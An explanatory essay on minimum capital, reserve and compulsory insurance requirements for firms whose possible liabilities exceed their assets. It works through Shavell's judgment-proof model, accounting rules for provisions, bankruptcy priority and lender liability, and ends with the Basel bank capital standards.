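# Minimum capital and reserve requirements for firms facing catastrophic liability

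## Why firms that cannot pay for a disaster take too little care

A minimum capital or reserve requirement obliges a firm to have at least a stated amount of money before it may carry on a dangerous business. Rules of this kind are common. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) gives American examples from driving, construction, banking and the transport of hazardous waste. Governments probably adopt them mainly so that injured people get paid. Economists also want them because they affect what a firm does before anyone is hurt, an argument that starts with company law.

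A company is legally separate from its shareholders, who have *limited liability*. If the company fails, they lose what they paid for their shares and owe nothing more. If a court awards $2 billion against a company, the claimants can collect from the company's assets but ordinarily not from the shareholders' houses and savings. In exceptional cases, judges "pierce the corporate veil" and hold a shareholder responsible. Limited liability lets thousands of strangers invest in one business without watching it closely, but it also caps the owners' losses without capping their gains. Founders can get this protection for little money. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, noted that American state statutes typically set no minimum capital for forming a company, and that some states had repealed old minimums of $1,000 or less.

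### The judgment-proof problem

A party is *judgment-proof* when it cannot pay in full the damages that a court would award. Some lawyers use the term only for people with no assets, but Shavell applies it to any shortfall. His broader sense is more useful for companies, since an oil spill, a harmful drug or a release of radioactive material can exhaust even a large company's assets. J. S. Summers analysed the effect on care in *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), for parties who are indifferent to risk and cannot buy insurance. Shavell's 1986 paper added insurance and separated the decision to take up an activity from the decision about how carefully to do it.

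His later article gives the simplest example, in which a party with $100,000 in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm. The expected harm, the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, is $10,000. But the party can lose only its $100,000, so its expected liability is $1,000, and other people bear the remaining $9,000 of expected harm.

As a result, the party does too much of the activity. Leaving aside what it spends on precautions, it will go ahead with any venture worth more than $1,000 to it, even though the venture costs society $10,000. Shavell's 1986 example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because the utility itself can lose no more than $100 million. The party also takes too little care. A $400 precaution that lowers the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.9% prevents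 $1,000 of expected harm but saves the party only $100, so the party will not buy it.

Let *x* be the amount spent on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, *h* the harm and *y* the party's assets. The socially best level of care minimises *x* + *p(x)h*. At that level, the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, so −*p*′(*x*)*h* = 1. A party with assets below *h* instead minimises *x* + *p(x)y*, which gives −*p*′(*x*)*y* = 1. Since *y* is smaller than *h*, the party spends less on care. Shavell proves that as a party's assets fall, it takes less care and the combined cost of care and accidents rises.

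How much sooner it stops depends on how well care works. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling the spending on care halves the chance of an accident, and that $1,000 of care leaves a chance of 1%, so that *p(x)* = 10/*x*. With $100,000 to lose, the party minimizes its own costs by spending $1,000. With the full $1,000,000 to lose, it would spend about $3,160, and the chance would fall to about 0.32%. Care and expected harm together would come to about $6,300, down from $11,000. A venture worth $8,000 before these costs would therefore be worth having with $3,160 of care, but would do more harm than good with $1,000. The judgment-proof party spends the $1,000 and goes ahead, because its own costs are only $2,000.

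All this assumes *strict liability*, under which whoever causes the harm pays for it. Under a *negligence* rule, a party pays only if it took less than due care. Shavell shows that the shortfall in care is smaller under this rule, because taking due care removes the liability altogether. On the illustrative figures, a party with more than about $250,000 would take full care under a negligence rule, while the one with $100,000 still would not. This depends on the court knowing what due care is, which is hard when the technology is new. A negligence rule also does not correct the first error, since a party that takes due care pays nothing for the harm it still causes.

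Voluntary insurance does not solve this problem either, because the parties least able to pay have the least reason to buy it. Someone with $30,000 who insures against a liability of $100,000 spends 70% of the premium on losses he would never have had to bear. In Shavell's model, a party that is indifferent to risk therefore buys no insurance if its assets are less than the harm, and a party that dislikes risk buys it only if its assets exceed a certain level.

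### Capital, reserves, insurance and bonds

"Capital" and "reserve" can refer to several different things, and a rule that confuses them may leave no money where its drafters expected it. A hypothetical chemical company will illustrate the differences.

| What the company owns | $ million | Who has a claim on it | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and securities | 150 | Bank loan, secured on the plant | 400 |
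| Plant, patents and other assets | 850 | Bonds and suppliers' bills | 300 |
| | | Provision for lawsuits under way | 50 |
| | | Capital (the owners' share) | 250 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **Total** | **1,000** |

*Capital* is the $250 million that would be left for the owners after the company paid all its debts. The company spent most of it on plant long ago, so it is not a separate fund of cash. Capital absorbs losses, since the company's assets can lose $250 million in value before creditors lose anything. A minimum capital requirement therefore makes a company raise more of its funding from owners and less from lenders. Bank capital rules set a higher minimum for banks with riskier assets.

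A *bank reserve requirement* concerns a bank's assets. It sets how much cash the bank must keep against its customers' deposits. A bank could meet it entirely with depositors' money while having almost no capital. The US Federal Reserve cut its reserve requirement to zero in March 2020, but banks remained subject to capital requirements.

An *accounting reserve*, or provision, is the $50 million line. It records the company's estimate of a payment it will probably have to make. Booking it lowers reported profit and capital but moves no cash. Deloitte's *Loss Contingencies and Commitments*, a guide to the American rules, quotes the standard's warning that people confuse such entries with money set aside, and that the entry by itself gives no financial protection. An insurer's *claims reserves* are the same kind of entry. They record its estimate of what it still has to pay for accidents that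 have already happened, including those that nobody has yet reported. Insurance regulators also require the insurer to hold assets to match these reserves. For future accidents, the insurer relies on premiums and its own capital.

With *liability insurance*, an insurer charges a company a premium and agrees to pay damages on its behalf up to a limit. With a *surety bond*, the surety promises a third party, often a government agency, that it will pay up to a fixed sum if the company fails to meet an obligation. The surety may then recover the money from the company. The bond therefore protects the public against non-payment, but a solvent company still bears the cost.

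### Why a company books nothing for an unprecedented catastrophe

Accounting rules forbid companies from recording a provision for an explosion that has not happened, even though cautious managers might want to. The US rule is ASC 450, whose core dates from 1975. *AU Section 337B* (1975), an exhibit in the standards of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, reprints the original wording. A company must charge a loss against income if it has probably incurred a liability by the date of the accounts and can reasonably estimate the amount. "Probable" means that the future event that would confirm the loss is likely to occur.

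An unprecedented catastrophe meets none of the conditions for a provision. No accident has happened, so the company has no liability at the date of the accounts. Under the 1975 text, a company cannot make a provision even for an accident that happens between that date and publication. The event is also unlikely in any given year, and the company has little basis for a reasonable estimate of the damages because nothing comparable is on record.

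An economist would multiply the loss by its probability, so a 1% chance of a $2 billion loss counts as $20 million. ASC 450 uses a probability threshold instead. Deloitte explains that a fair-value measure gives weight to events that are less than probable, whereas under ASC 450 a company recognises nothing for them. When a loss is probable, according to KPMG's *Contingencies, commitments and guarantees* (2025), the company books the amount for which it expects to settle, or the lowest figure in a range if no figure is better than the others. In an example from the 1975 text, a tax dispute will probably cost a company $2 million and might cost $8 million more, and the company books $2 million. Even after a disaster, the provision may therefore be well below the eventual bill.

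Readers of the accounts may not learn of the exposure from the notes either. ASC 450 requires a note if there is a reasonable possibility that the company has already incurred a loss, but not if the chance is remote. *FASB Statement No. 5*, an article in the *Financial Analysts Journal*, objected that the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which wrote the 1975 rule, had also treated disclosure of missing or inadequate insurance as generally unnecessary. The objection seems fair, because an outsider would need to know about gaps in the insurance of a company that might be judgment-proof.

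Companies in many other countries follow IAS 37, an international standard that has the same effect. According to ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountants' institute, it allows a provision only where a past event has created a present obligation, payment is probable and the amount can be estimated reliably. Under the IFRS Foundation's *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets*, anything else goes into the notes or, if the chance of payment is remote, is left out entirely. The international board has been revising the standard but is keeping the past-event condition. The revision is expected to lead companies to recognise some provisions earlier, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Provisions—Targeted Improvements* (2026), a staff paper from June.

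Some American insurers once booked reserves for future disasters. *Accounting Series Release No. 134* (1973), from the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes property and casualty insurers that charged part of the major losses they expected in later years against each period's income. They argued that premiums include an amount for irregular losses, so the accounts should match that income with those losses. The 1975 standard ended the practice. The ban is defensible, because a reserve against an event that nobody can date or measure makes it easy for managers to smooth profits. But it means that a catastrophe reserve needs its own rule, which has to require firms to hold actual assets, because recording a liability does not provide money to pay claims.

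### What injured people can collect

Suppose the explosion happens and courts award $2 billion in damages. The company goes bankrupt, and a hurried sale of its assets raises $700 million. American law sets the order in which creditors are paid. The bank holds the plant as collateral, so it takes its $400 million first if the plant sells for at least that much. Bankruptcy costs, some unpaid wages and certain taxes come next. If these total $30 million, $270 million is left for the *unsecured creditors*, who hold no collateral and share in proportion to what the company owes them. Bondholders and suppliers claim $300 million, the earlier litigants $50 million and the newly injured $2 billion. Each gets about 11.5 cents on the dollar, so the people hurt in the explosion receive about $230 million. The shareholders, who receive nothing, don't have to make up the difference.

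Injured people thus rank ahead of the owners but level with the bondholders, who chose to lend and charged interest for the risk. A bank can demand collateral before lending. People who live near the plant negotiated no such terms, and each asset the company pledges to a lender leaves less to pay their claims. Legislators could change this order, as Congress did when it made a narrow exception that ranks claims for death and injury caused by drunk driving above ordinary unsecured claims. Bondholders generally have no claim on liability insurance, so a $500 million policy would pay the injured without giving bondholders a share.

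A high stock-market value does not ensure that a company can pay for a disaster. Suppose the company's shares were worth $5 billion the day before the explosion. That figure is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and it reflects what investors expect the business to earn in future. The value belongs to the shareholders, and the company does not hold it as cash. To pay the injured, the company would have to sell new shares or borrow against future profits, and investors will provide the money only if they expect those profits to exceed the judgment and the company's other debts. If the explosion ends the business, the shares lose their value when the company needs money for the claims.

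The company's $5 billion value may still help victims get paid. If the business survives, the company may be able to raise the money, or a bankruptcy court may approve a plan that gives creditors shares in the reorganised firm. Owners also have more reason to be careful if they stand to lose $5 billion rather than the $250 million on the balance sheet. A valuable company with few assets to seize, as a young technology firm may be, can have fairly strong incentives to take care and still leave its victims unpaid.

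### Two purposes and two amounts

Improving incentives and compensating victims are separate goals, and a policy can achieve one without the other. Shavell's 1986 paper lists a publicly financed fund among the ways to compensate the injured, which would pay them but leave the company as careless as before. In his 2005 article, he emphasizes incentives because he considers lawsuits an expensive way to compensate victims, citing a 2002 report in which victims received only 42% of what American defendants paid out. That figure is old and covers the whole tort system, so it may be a poor guide to the cost of settling claims after a single large disaster.

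Paying victims in full also requires money equal to the damages, while a smaller sum may be enough to give firms adequate incentives. In Shavell's 2005 model, the best asset requirement is always below the harm, because a party that can almost cover the harm behaves almost as it should, and excluding it would mostly sacrifice useful activity. In the earlier illustrative example, a party with $500,000 at stake would spend about $2,240 on care, and the combined cost of care and expected harm would be about $6,700, compared with $11,000 for the party with $100,000 at stake and $6,300 at best. Raising the amount at stake from $100,000 to $500,000, half the harm, therefore achieves roughly nine-tenths of the possible reduction in combined cost, but victims would still be $500,000 short after an accident.

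## Choosing between a capital requirement, compulsory insurance and safety rules

A minimum asset requirement may lead owners to put more money at risk, which gives them a reason to be careful, or it may only keep poorer parties out. Shavell's 2005 model treats each party's assets as fixed, so it captures only the second effect. In the model, an asset requirement does not make the remaining parties more careful. Compulsory insurance and safety rules can do so if someone is able to observe how careful those parties are.

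### Whom an asset requirement should keep out

The model adds each party's gain from the activity, *g*, to the variables of the basic judgment-proof problem: care *x*, the chance of an accident *p(x)*, harm *h* and assets *y*. The government knows the size of the harm, how care affects the chance of an accident, and how gains and assets vary across the population. It can check any one party's assets but not that party's gain or care.

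A party's activity benefits society if the party's gain, *g*, exceeds the cost of care, *x*, plus the expected harm, *p(x)h*. A judgment-proof party can lose no more than its assets, *y*, so it weighs its gain against only *x* + *p(x)y*. Some parties therefore go ahead although they do more harm than good. Others take too little care but gain so much that society is still better off if they take part. An asset requirement shuts out both groups because the government cannot tell them apart. The best requirement balances the harm it prevents against the useful activity it stops.

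The best capital requirement is always below the full harm, because parties that can almost cover the harm behave almost as they should. Suppose the harm is $100 million and the government lowers the requirement from $100 million to $99 million. A few of the newly admitted parties will go ahead when they should not, but only where their gain is slightly less than the cost, so society loses almost nothing. Society also benefits from admitting parties with large gains, so a small cut below the full harm is always worthwhile.

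Whether there should be any minimum asset requirement depends on the parties with no assets. They have nothing to lose, so they take no care and go ahead however little they gain. On average, each adds *E(g)* − *p(0)h* to social welfare, where *E(g)* is the average gain, *p(0)* is the chance of harm without care, and *h* is the size of the harm. If that figure is zero or more, the activity is worthwhile on average even when these parties engage in it, so there is no need to exclude them or anyone with more assets. If it is negative, some requirement above zero increases welfare. For a harm of $100 million and a 5% chance of harm without care, the average gain would have to be below $5 million to justify a requirement. The condition is hard to apply because a regulator must estimate how often firms that took no precautions would cause a disaster, and the records of operating firms do not show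 that.

### What insurance adds

Most of the statutes Shavell examined let a party make up a shortfall in assets with insurance. In his notation, a party with assets *y* that pays a premium *π* for cover of *c* must satisfy *y* − *π* + *c* ≥ *z*, where *z* is the required amount. He assumes that insurers charge only the expected cost of claims.

If insurers can observe care and price it, a party that needs insurance behaves as though it had *z* to lose, because better care lowers its premium as well as the chance of losing its remaining assets. The party with $100,000 turned down a $400 precaution because it would have saved only $100. With $500,000 of cover, it would buy the precaution, because its premium would fall by $500.

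Shavell proves that in this case the best insurance requirement beats the best asset requirement. He replaces the best asset requirement with an insurance requirement whose premium would just use up that amount of assets. The new rule excludes the same parties, but those with more assets who have to buy cover now have more at stake. They take more care, and fewer of them engage in the activity when they shouldn't.

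Some people may still be unable to afford cover for the full harm. If there is a 1% chance of a $1 million harm, full cover costs $10,000, and a driver who values driving at more than that may not have the cash. Firms can often borrow against future profits, so Shavell concludes that full cover is desirable for them if insurers can observe how much care they take.

Compulsory insurance can work better than an asset requirement even if insurers can't observe how careful parties are. In Shavell's first example, an accident would cause harm of 100 and has a probability of 0.1 however careful anyone is, so expected harm is 10. Two-thirds of the parties would gain 5 from taking part and one-third would gain 15, so only those who would gain 15 should take part. With an asset requirement of 50, only parties in that group do, because anyone with more than 50 faces expected liability of more than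 5. Without a requirement, all parties with less than 50 would take part, at an average loss to society of about 1.7 each. The best asset requirement is therefore 50, but it shuts out the poorer parties who would gain 15.

If the government instead requires 100 in assets and insurance combined, a party with 40 buys cover of about 66.7 for a premium of about 6.7 and keeps 33.3. Its expected cost is the premium plus a tenth of its remaining assets, which equals the expected harm of 10. Every party that must insure and has at least 10, the price of full cover, faces the same expected cost. Parties that would gain 5 therefore stay out, and those that would gain 15 go ahead. Compared with the asset requirement, the insurance rule also admits parties that would gain 15 and have assets between 10 and 50, and each adds a net benefit of 5.

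### Insurers that cannot observe care

Care made no difference in that example. When care does make a difference and insurers cannot observe it, insurance weakens the incentive to take care, which economists call *moral hazard*. This usually happens because the insurer pays damages that the insured party would otherwise have paid. Someone with $200,000 who may owe $100,000 could lose $100,000 without insurance, but only $20,000 with $80,000 of cover.

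Judgment-proof parties also face a less familiar kind of moral hazard, which comes from paying the premium. A person with $200,000 who may owe $1 million will lose everything after an accident, with or without $500,000 of cover. If he has paid a $30,000 premium for that cover, he has only $170,000 left to lose, so he takes less care.

For rare events this second effect may be small. If the chance of harm is 1%, $500,000 of cover costs $5,000, which reduces the stake of a party with $100,000 by only 5%. It is also the only effect under Shavell's rule when the requirement is no higher than the harm, since a party that buys the minimum cover could still lose all its remaining assets. A rule that made every firm insure the whole harm, regardless of its assets, would be worse in this respect, because a firm rich enough to pay for the harm itself would no longer have anything at stake.

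Shavell's second example shows how an asset requirement can be the better choice. Half the parties have assets of 20 and half have 50, and in each group half would gain 5 from the activity and half would gain 13. Harm is again 100. Care costs 2.49 and lowers the chance of harm from 15% to 10%, which cuts expected harm from 15 to 10. A careful party's activity therefore costs society 12.49, so those who gain 13 should take part, with care, and those who gain 5 should not.

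An uninsured party with assets of 50 takes care, because care lowers its expected liability by 2.50. For a party with assets of 20, care lowers it by only 1, so the party does not take care. Even a gain of 13 from the activity is then less than the expected harm of 15. The table shows the results of applying different rules to these figures. The last column gives the net benefit to society, averaged over all parties, including those who stay out of the activity.

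| Requirement | Who takes part | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone with 20, without care; those with 50 who gain 13, with care | −2.87 |
| Assets of 50 | Those with 50 who gain 13, with care | 0.13 |
| Assets and insurance of 50 | Everyone who gains 13, but only those with 50 take care | −0.37 |
| Assets and insurance of 100 | Nobody | 0 |

An insurance requirement drives out the careless parties with assets of 20 only if it exceeds about 86.7. At that level, parties with assets of 50 must also insure, and paying the premium leaves them with less than 46.34 to lose. They then stop taking care, because it costs 2.49 and saves them less than 2.32. Insurers expect this and set premiums to reflect it, and just above 86.7 the activity is unprofitable for everyone.

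The example proves that an asset requirement can do better than an insurance requirement, which is all Shavell needed to show, but the result depends on a small margin. Taking care saves the parties with assets of 50 only 0.01, so a premium of 0.2 is enough to stop them from doing it. If care cost 2 instead of 2.49, an insurance requirement of 87 would do as well as the asset requirement. The danger that premiums will discourage care is greatest where they are large compared with a firm's assets and good care is only just worth its cost to the firm.

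### When the victims are customers

*Minimum Asset Requirements* (Shavell 2002), an earlier version of the argument, models firms in a competitive market. If the victims are strangers to the firms, as assumed so far, firms that will never pay for all the harm they do can sell too cheaply, and the industry produces too much. An asset requirement raises the price and removes the least careful firms, although some of these firms may have the lowest production costs.

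If the victims are the firm's own customers, he finds that the requirement does more harm than good. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of causing its buyer a loss of 100. A seller with assets of 40 would leave an injured buyer 60 short, an expected loss of 6, so informed buyers will pay it 6 less than they would pay a fully solvent seller. If buyers can also see how safe each firm's product is, the seller recovers the value of extra care through a higher price, so it takes the right amount of care. If buyers can see only its assets, the seller takes too little care, but buyers expect this and buy only if the product is still worth the price. A minimum would only prevent sales that both sides wanted. Firms need not be forced to reveal their assets, because the richest gain by publishing theirs, then the next richest, and so on, until buyers assume that any firm that doesn't publish is poor.

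Shavell gives one exception, for a market in which buyers have no way to learn what assets sellers have. A few sellers with dangerous goods and no assets can then make buyers so wary that careful sellers lose business too, and a minimum asset requirement would restore it. But he argues that a government able to enforce the requirement must be able to observe sellers' assets, so it could publish them instead.

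The result depends on buyers knowing how large the risk is or being able to infer it from a firm's assets. This is plausible for a builder whose houses sometimes leak, but much less plausible for a hazard that has not yet occurred, because buyers do not ask for a discount for a danger they have not heard of. The original problem also returns when a disaster harms people other than the firm's customers.

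### Firms that raise or hide assets

Firms can sell shares, so some that would leave the market under the fixed-asset model may instead raise the capital they need. Shavell accepts this and concludes that the best requirement is therefore higher, since fewer useful firms will leave. The requirement should still tend to be lower than the harm a firm could cause, because raising capital costs money.

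New capital is the main benefit in Rohan Pitchford's model. *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford 1995) examines what happens if the law makes a lender pay for accidents at a dangerous business whose owner has borrowed to run it. The owner's care depends on the gap between what she keeps if nothing goes wrong and what she keeps after an accident. A lender that may have to pay victims charges more for the loan, so the owner keeps less if nothing goes wrong. This narrows the gap, and accidents may become more frequent.

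An owner who invests more of her own money has more to lose from an accident. Suppose that a project costs 100 and pays back 120, and that an accident with a 10% chance would wipe out both owner and lender. If the owner puts in 10 and borrows 90, the lender must ask for 100 to break even, so the owner has 20 to lose when she decides how careful to be. If she puts in 40 and borrows 60, the lender asks for about 67, and she has about 53 to lose. In Pitchford's model, the best minimum capital requirement is therefore the most that the owner can invest. He finds that partial lender liability can be equally efficient and may provide more money for the victim.

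Boyer and Laffont (1995), in *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, object that Pitchford takes the owner's wealth as given. They argue that if the rules adapt to whatever wealth owners have, people with little wealth will end up running the hazardous industries. If the law instead required owners to have enough to pay for an accident, they argue, preventing accidents would no longer conflict with paying victims. This solution works only where such owners exist. In a reply to other critics, also titled *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, Pitchford (2001) accepted that lenders' wealth and bargaining power reduce the perverse effect of making them liable.

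Owners can also borrow against a firm's assets and take the money out, so that accident victims find little to seize. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) begins with New York taxi owners who did this with their medallions, licences worth about $275,000 each. In the paper's worked example, an owner borrows $300 to buy a medallion and will earn $200. An accident would do $1,000 of harm, and $18 of effort lowers its probability from 20% to 10%. If only the medallion is collateral for the loan, the owner still has the $200 of earnings to lose. The effort reduces his expected loss by $20, so he makes it. If he also borrows against the earnings and spends the money, he has nothing left to lose and no longer makes the effort.

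Paying victims before the secured lender would remove the reason to borrow too much, but the lender would then bear some of the risk and ask for about $333 back. The owner's stake would fall to $167 and effort would save him only $16.70, so he would again make no effort. Che and Spier would therefore let lenders rank first for the $300 that the business needs and put them behind the victims for anything above that. The example also matters for capital requirements, because an owner can comply with one and still have nothing at stake if it counts assets that a lender has already claimed or applies only on the day the firm gets its licence.

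### Care that limits the size of a disaster

In Shavell's model, care reduces the chance of an accident but not its size, which describes a speed limiter better than a containment wall. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, instead assume that the chance of an accident, *p*, is fixed and that care reduces the harm, *h(x)*.

Parties then take either full care or none. A party that an accident will bankrupt anyway gains nothing by making the damage somewhat smaller, because it loses all its assets in either case. It takes care only if full care costs it less than the expected loss of everything it owns. With *x\** as the right amount of care, that means *x\** + *ph(x\*)* ≤ *py*, or

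*y* ≥ *h(x\*)* + *x\**/*p*.

Suppose the chance of an accident is 1%, and that spending $1 million on care reduces the harm from $1 billion to $300 million. A firm would then take care only if its assets exceeded $400 million, which is $300 million plus $1 million divided by 0.01. A firm with $350 million could pay every victim in full if it took care, but it would take none. Care and expected damages would cost it $4 million, while its expected loss without care is only $3.5 million, or 1% of its assets.

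The best asset requirement may therefore be higher than the harm that a careful firm would cause, here $300 million. In some cases it should be $400 million, which excludes every firm that would neglect care. With these figures, that is best if the firms with assets just below $400 million that choose to take part would gain less than $10 million on average, which is the expected harm from a careless firm. Shavell's argument for a small cut in the requirement fails here because a firm just below $400 million takes no care. The requirement is still below the $1 billion of harm that a careless firm would cause, so advice to set it at "less than the harm" is ambiguous unless it specifies whether the harm is that of a careful or a careless firm.

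Kim and Koh also find that letting firms count insurance toward the requirement never makes society worse off and usually makes it better off, with a required amount at least as high as before. Their argument here is less convincing for the poorest firms. In their model, the insurer pays a fixed sum after any accident, and a firm that has limited the damage keeps what is left. An ordinary liability policy pays only the damages owed, so a firm with $4 million in assets and $400 million of cover would save money for its insurer, but not for itself, by containing an accident. Unless the insurer can check the containment measures and reflect them in the premium, such a firm has no financial reason to install any.

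### Harm that exceeds any firm's assets

Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and the richest firm in the industry has $5 billion. That firm will spend no more on a precaution than 5% of the expected harm the precaution prevents, or 10% if the firm doubles its capital. No capital requirement that a firm could meet would make it take enough care.

A capital requirement that covers only part of the potential harm may still help a good deal. The earlier illustration assumed that doubling spending on care halves the chance of an accident. On that assumption, a firm with capital at stake equal to 5% of the harm spends about 22% of what it should on care, and care and expected harm together cost about 2.35 times the minimum. At 25%, the firm spends half of what it should, and the combined cost falls to 1.25 times the minimum. But if care can only limit the damage and not make the disaster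 less likely, Kim and Koh's threshold applies, and raising the capital from 5% to 25% may change nothing.

The rule that the best requirement is below the harm gives little guidance when the harm is this large. In Shavell's model, the case for excluding parties from the activity weakens as their assets increase. If it still holds for the richest firm, the best requirement is one that no firm can meet, which amounts to a ban. The case holds if the gains of the firms that would take part are less than the cost of their care plus the whole expected harm, including the part they would never pay.

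Insurance can raise the amount at stake above a firm's own assets, but insurers can also run out of money. Che and Spier observe that companies, public bodies and individuals all have limited resources, while the potential for harm is arguably boundless. Raising the statutory requirement beyond what insurers can pay neither increases compensation nor gives firms more reason to take care.

### Safety rules and what regulators know

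A safety rule applies to a firm regardless of its assets. It can require containment measures that a judgment-proof firm would never pay for, and it can let a small firm enter the market if it is willing to comply. Shavell assumes that the state cannot observe care and therefore cannot regulate it, so his model doesn't show that capital requirements or insurance are better than safety rules. He lists safety regulation among the alternatives and leaves the comparison to later research.

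Suppose that, in his second example, an inspector can make every participant spend the 2.49 on care. Parties with assets of 20 then face a total cost of 4.49, the care plus a 10% chance of losing 20. Even those who gain only 5 go ahead, although their activity costs society 12.49. A safety rule alone makes people careful but leaves too many of them in the business, so the average result is a loss of 1.62 per party, far worse than under the asset requirement of 50.

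If the government also requires 100 in assets and insurance, each party faces the full 12.49. Everyone who gains 13 takes part and takes care, and everyone who gains 5 stays out. The net benefit is about 0.26 per party, which is twice what the asset requirement achieved alone and the most these figures allow. An insurer able to observe care would produce the same outcome without an inspector. In this example, having an outsider who can check care raises the net benefit more than any change to the required amount would.

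The usual objection to safety rules is that regulators know less than the people they regulate. Shavell suggests that the state may also be less expert than insurers at monitoring care. A firm with its own money at stake can choose the cheapest effective precaution, including one that no official has thought of, while a rule may require an outdated method. The objection is serious where technology changes quickly.

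Insurers, however, may not know enough about a firm to make it take proper care. Boyer and Laffont describe a case in which the lender has invested in monitoring the firm but the insurer has not, because its dealings with the firm are too small to justify the expense. An insurer that cannot see the firm's profits may find no policy that both breaks even and induces proper care. They conclude that making the lender fully liable gives the best result if the lender knows everything the firm knows. If it does not, full liability can make lenders refuse worthwhile projects, and partial liability is better. Insurers are also likely to be poor judges of a hazard that has never produced a claim.

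Regulators also need information to set a capital requirement. In Shavell's model, the government must know the harm, the effect of care and how gains vary across firms before it can find the best figure. A regulator without this information may still be able to confirm that a containment wall exists. Regulators who know little therefore have reason to prefer rules for precautions that are easy to check and clearly useful, and to rely on firms having money at stake to influence the many decisions that inspectors cannot monitor.

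### A decision procedure

A regulator can take the questions in this order.

1. Work out who would be hurt. If it is only customers who understand the risk, publish firms' assets and set no minimum.
2. Compare the plausible harm with what firms own, after secured debts. If they could pay in full, and could not easily move the money out of reach, ordinary liability may be enough.
3. Ask whether the activity would be worthwhile on average even if firms with nothing to lose carried it on without care. If so, a minimum will probably shut out more good than harm.
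4. Find out who can check care. If insurers can, require assets and insurance together, up to the harm or as much of it as insurers can really pay. If only an inspector can, combine safety rules with the same requirement. If nobody can, compare an asset requirement with an insurance requirement, and lean towards assets where premiums would take a large share of what firms have at stake.
5. Find out what care does. If it makes accidents less likely, a requirement well below the harm can achieve a lot. If it limits their size, look for the threshold below which firms take no care, and set the minimum there or order the containment measures directly.
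6. If the harm is beyond the means of firms and insurers together, rely on safety rules for the precautions that the money at stake will not buy. Where nobody can check those precautions either, and the expected harm exceeds the likely gain, refuse the licence.

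## How the Basel rules set a minimum for banks

Banks have been subject to an international minimum capital requirement since 1988. Supervisors have had to decide which assets are risky, what counts as capital and what to do when a bank runs short of it, and they have revised their answers several times. The economic models in the last section instead assume that a government can look up what a firm owns.

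### A committee without legal powers

The standards come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that meets at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, Switzerland. In 1988 its members came from twelve countries. It now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page from the Polish financial supervisor, KNF. Under its charter, the committee has no supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force, so it depends on its members to write the standards into their own rules.

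Basel standards bind American banks only once US regulators adopt them. A bank in Ohio therefore follows US regulations, which may be stricter or looser than the Basel text, or may arrive years later. US agencies adopted the 1988 accord in 1989, according to *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*. The three federal bank regulators had to publish proposals and invite comments before Basel III, the Basel Committee's standard after the financial crisis, could take effect in the United States (OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, 2012).

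### From a loan to the capital behind it

The Basel Committee's first accord, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), requires a bank to have capital equal to at least 8% of its *risk-weighted assets*. To calculate these, the bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight of 0%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% and adds the results. At least half of the 8% must be core capital, which is mostly shareholders' money.

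A $100 loan to a business has a weight of 100%, so it adds $100 to risk-weighted assets and requires $8 of capital. A $100 home mortgage has a weight of 50%, so it adds $50 and requires $4.

| $100 held as | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount | Minimum capital | Of which core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan to a private company | 100% | $100 | $8.00 | $4.00 |
| Mortgage on a home | 50% | $50 | $4.00 | $2.00 |
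| Loan to a bank in an OECD country | 20% | $20 | $1.60 | $0.80 |
| Bond issued by an OECD government | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Supervisors could choose a low weight instead of zero for government bonds.

A bank with $600 million of business loans, $300 million of mortgages and $100 million of government bonds has risk-weighted assets of 600 + 150 + 0 = $750 million, and it needs $60 million of capital. If it sells $100 million of the business loans and buys government bonds, the requirement falls to $52 million. The bank has improved its capital ratio without raising any money from its owners. The weights are meant to allow this if the new assets really are safer. But a bank can also lower its requirement by buying assets that are riskier than their weights imply, which is a form of regulatory arbitrage.

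The Committee preferred weights to a plain ratio of capital to total assets partly because a plain ratio discourages banks from holding safe, liquid assets. It set the mortgage weight at 50% because home loans had a record of very low losses in most countries. It admitted that other weights relied on "broad-brush judgements". The 100% weight for companies is one of the broadest, since it requires the same $8 of capital for a $100 loan to a failing restaurant as for a $100 loan to a profitable multinational.

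Banks also need capital for promises to lend, which they first convert into an equivalent loan. A $100 guarantee of someone's debt counts as $100. An unused $100 credit line that runs for more than a year counts as $50, so it needs $4 of capital if the customer is a company. Lines of a year or less, and those the bank can cancel at any time, counted as zero in 1988. The cancellable lines are in dispute again because American regulators now want to count 10% of them. Banks object that this would make them offer less credit, for example on cards. The regulators answer that a bank may not cancel its customers' credit lines in a crisis, even though it can.

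Basel II, agreed in 2004, let large banks calculate credit risk with their own models. A bank that rated its borrowers as safe could report much smaller risk-weighted assets. The 2017 revision of Basel III limited this reduction with an *output floor*, under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If a bank's models give $50 million and the standard weights give $100 million, the bank must use $72.5 million.

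### What counts as capital

The 1988 accord sorted capital into two tiers. Tier 1, or core capital, consisted of ordinary shares, certain preferred shares and "disclosed reserves", which are mostly retained profits rather than a store of cash. Tier 2 consisted of weaker forms of capital and could not exceed Tier 1.

The limits on Tier 2 reflected the Basel Committee's view that capital should be available to meet unexpected losses. Subordinated debt, which ranks behind a bank's other debts, could count only up to half the amount of Tier 1, because it matures and absorbs losses only in a liquidation. Banks could count unrealised gains on shares only after a 55% discount, because prices might fall and a sale would incur tax. Provisions against losses that a bank had already identified did not count, because that money was no longer free to meet unexpected losses. General provisions, against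 losses not yet identified, counted up to a limit. Banks asked for a looser definition, but the Committee refused changes that would have weakened the emphasis on high-quality capital.

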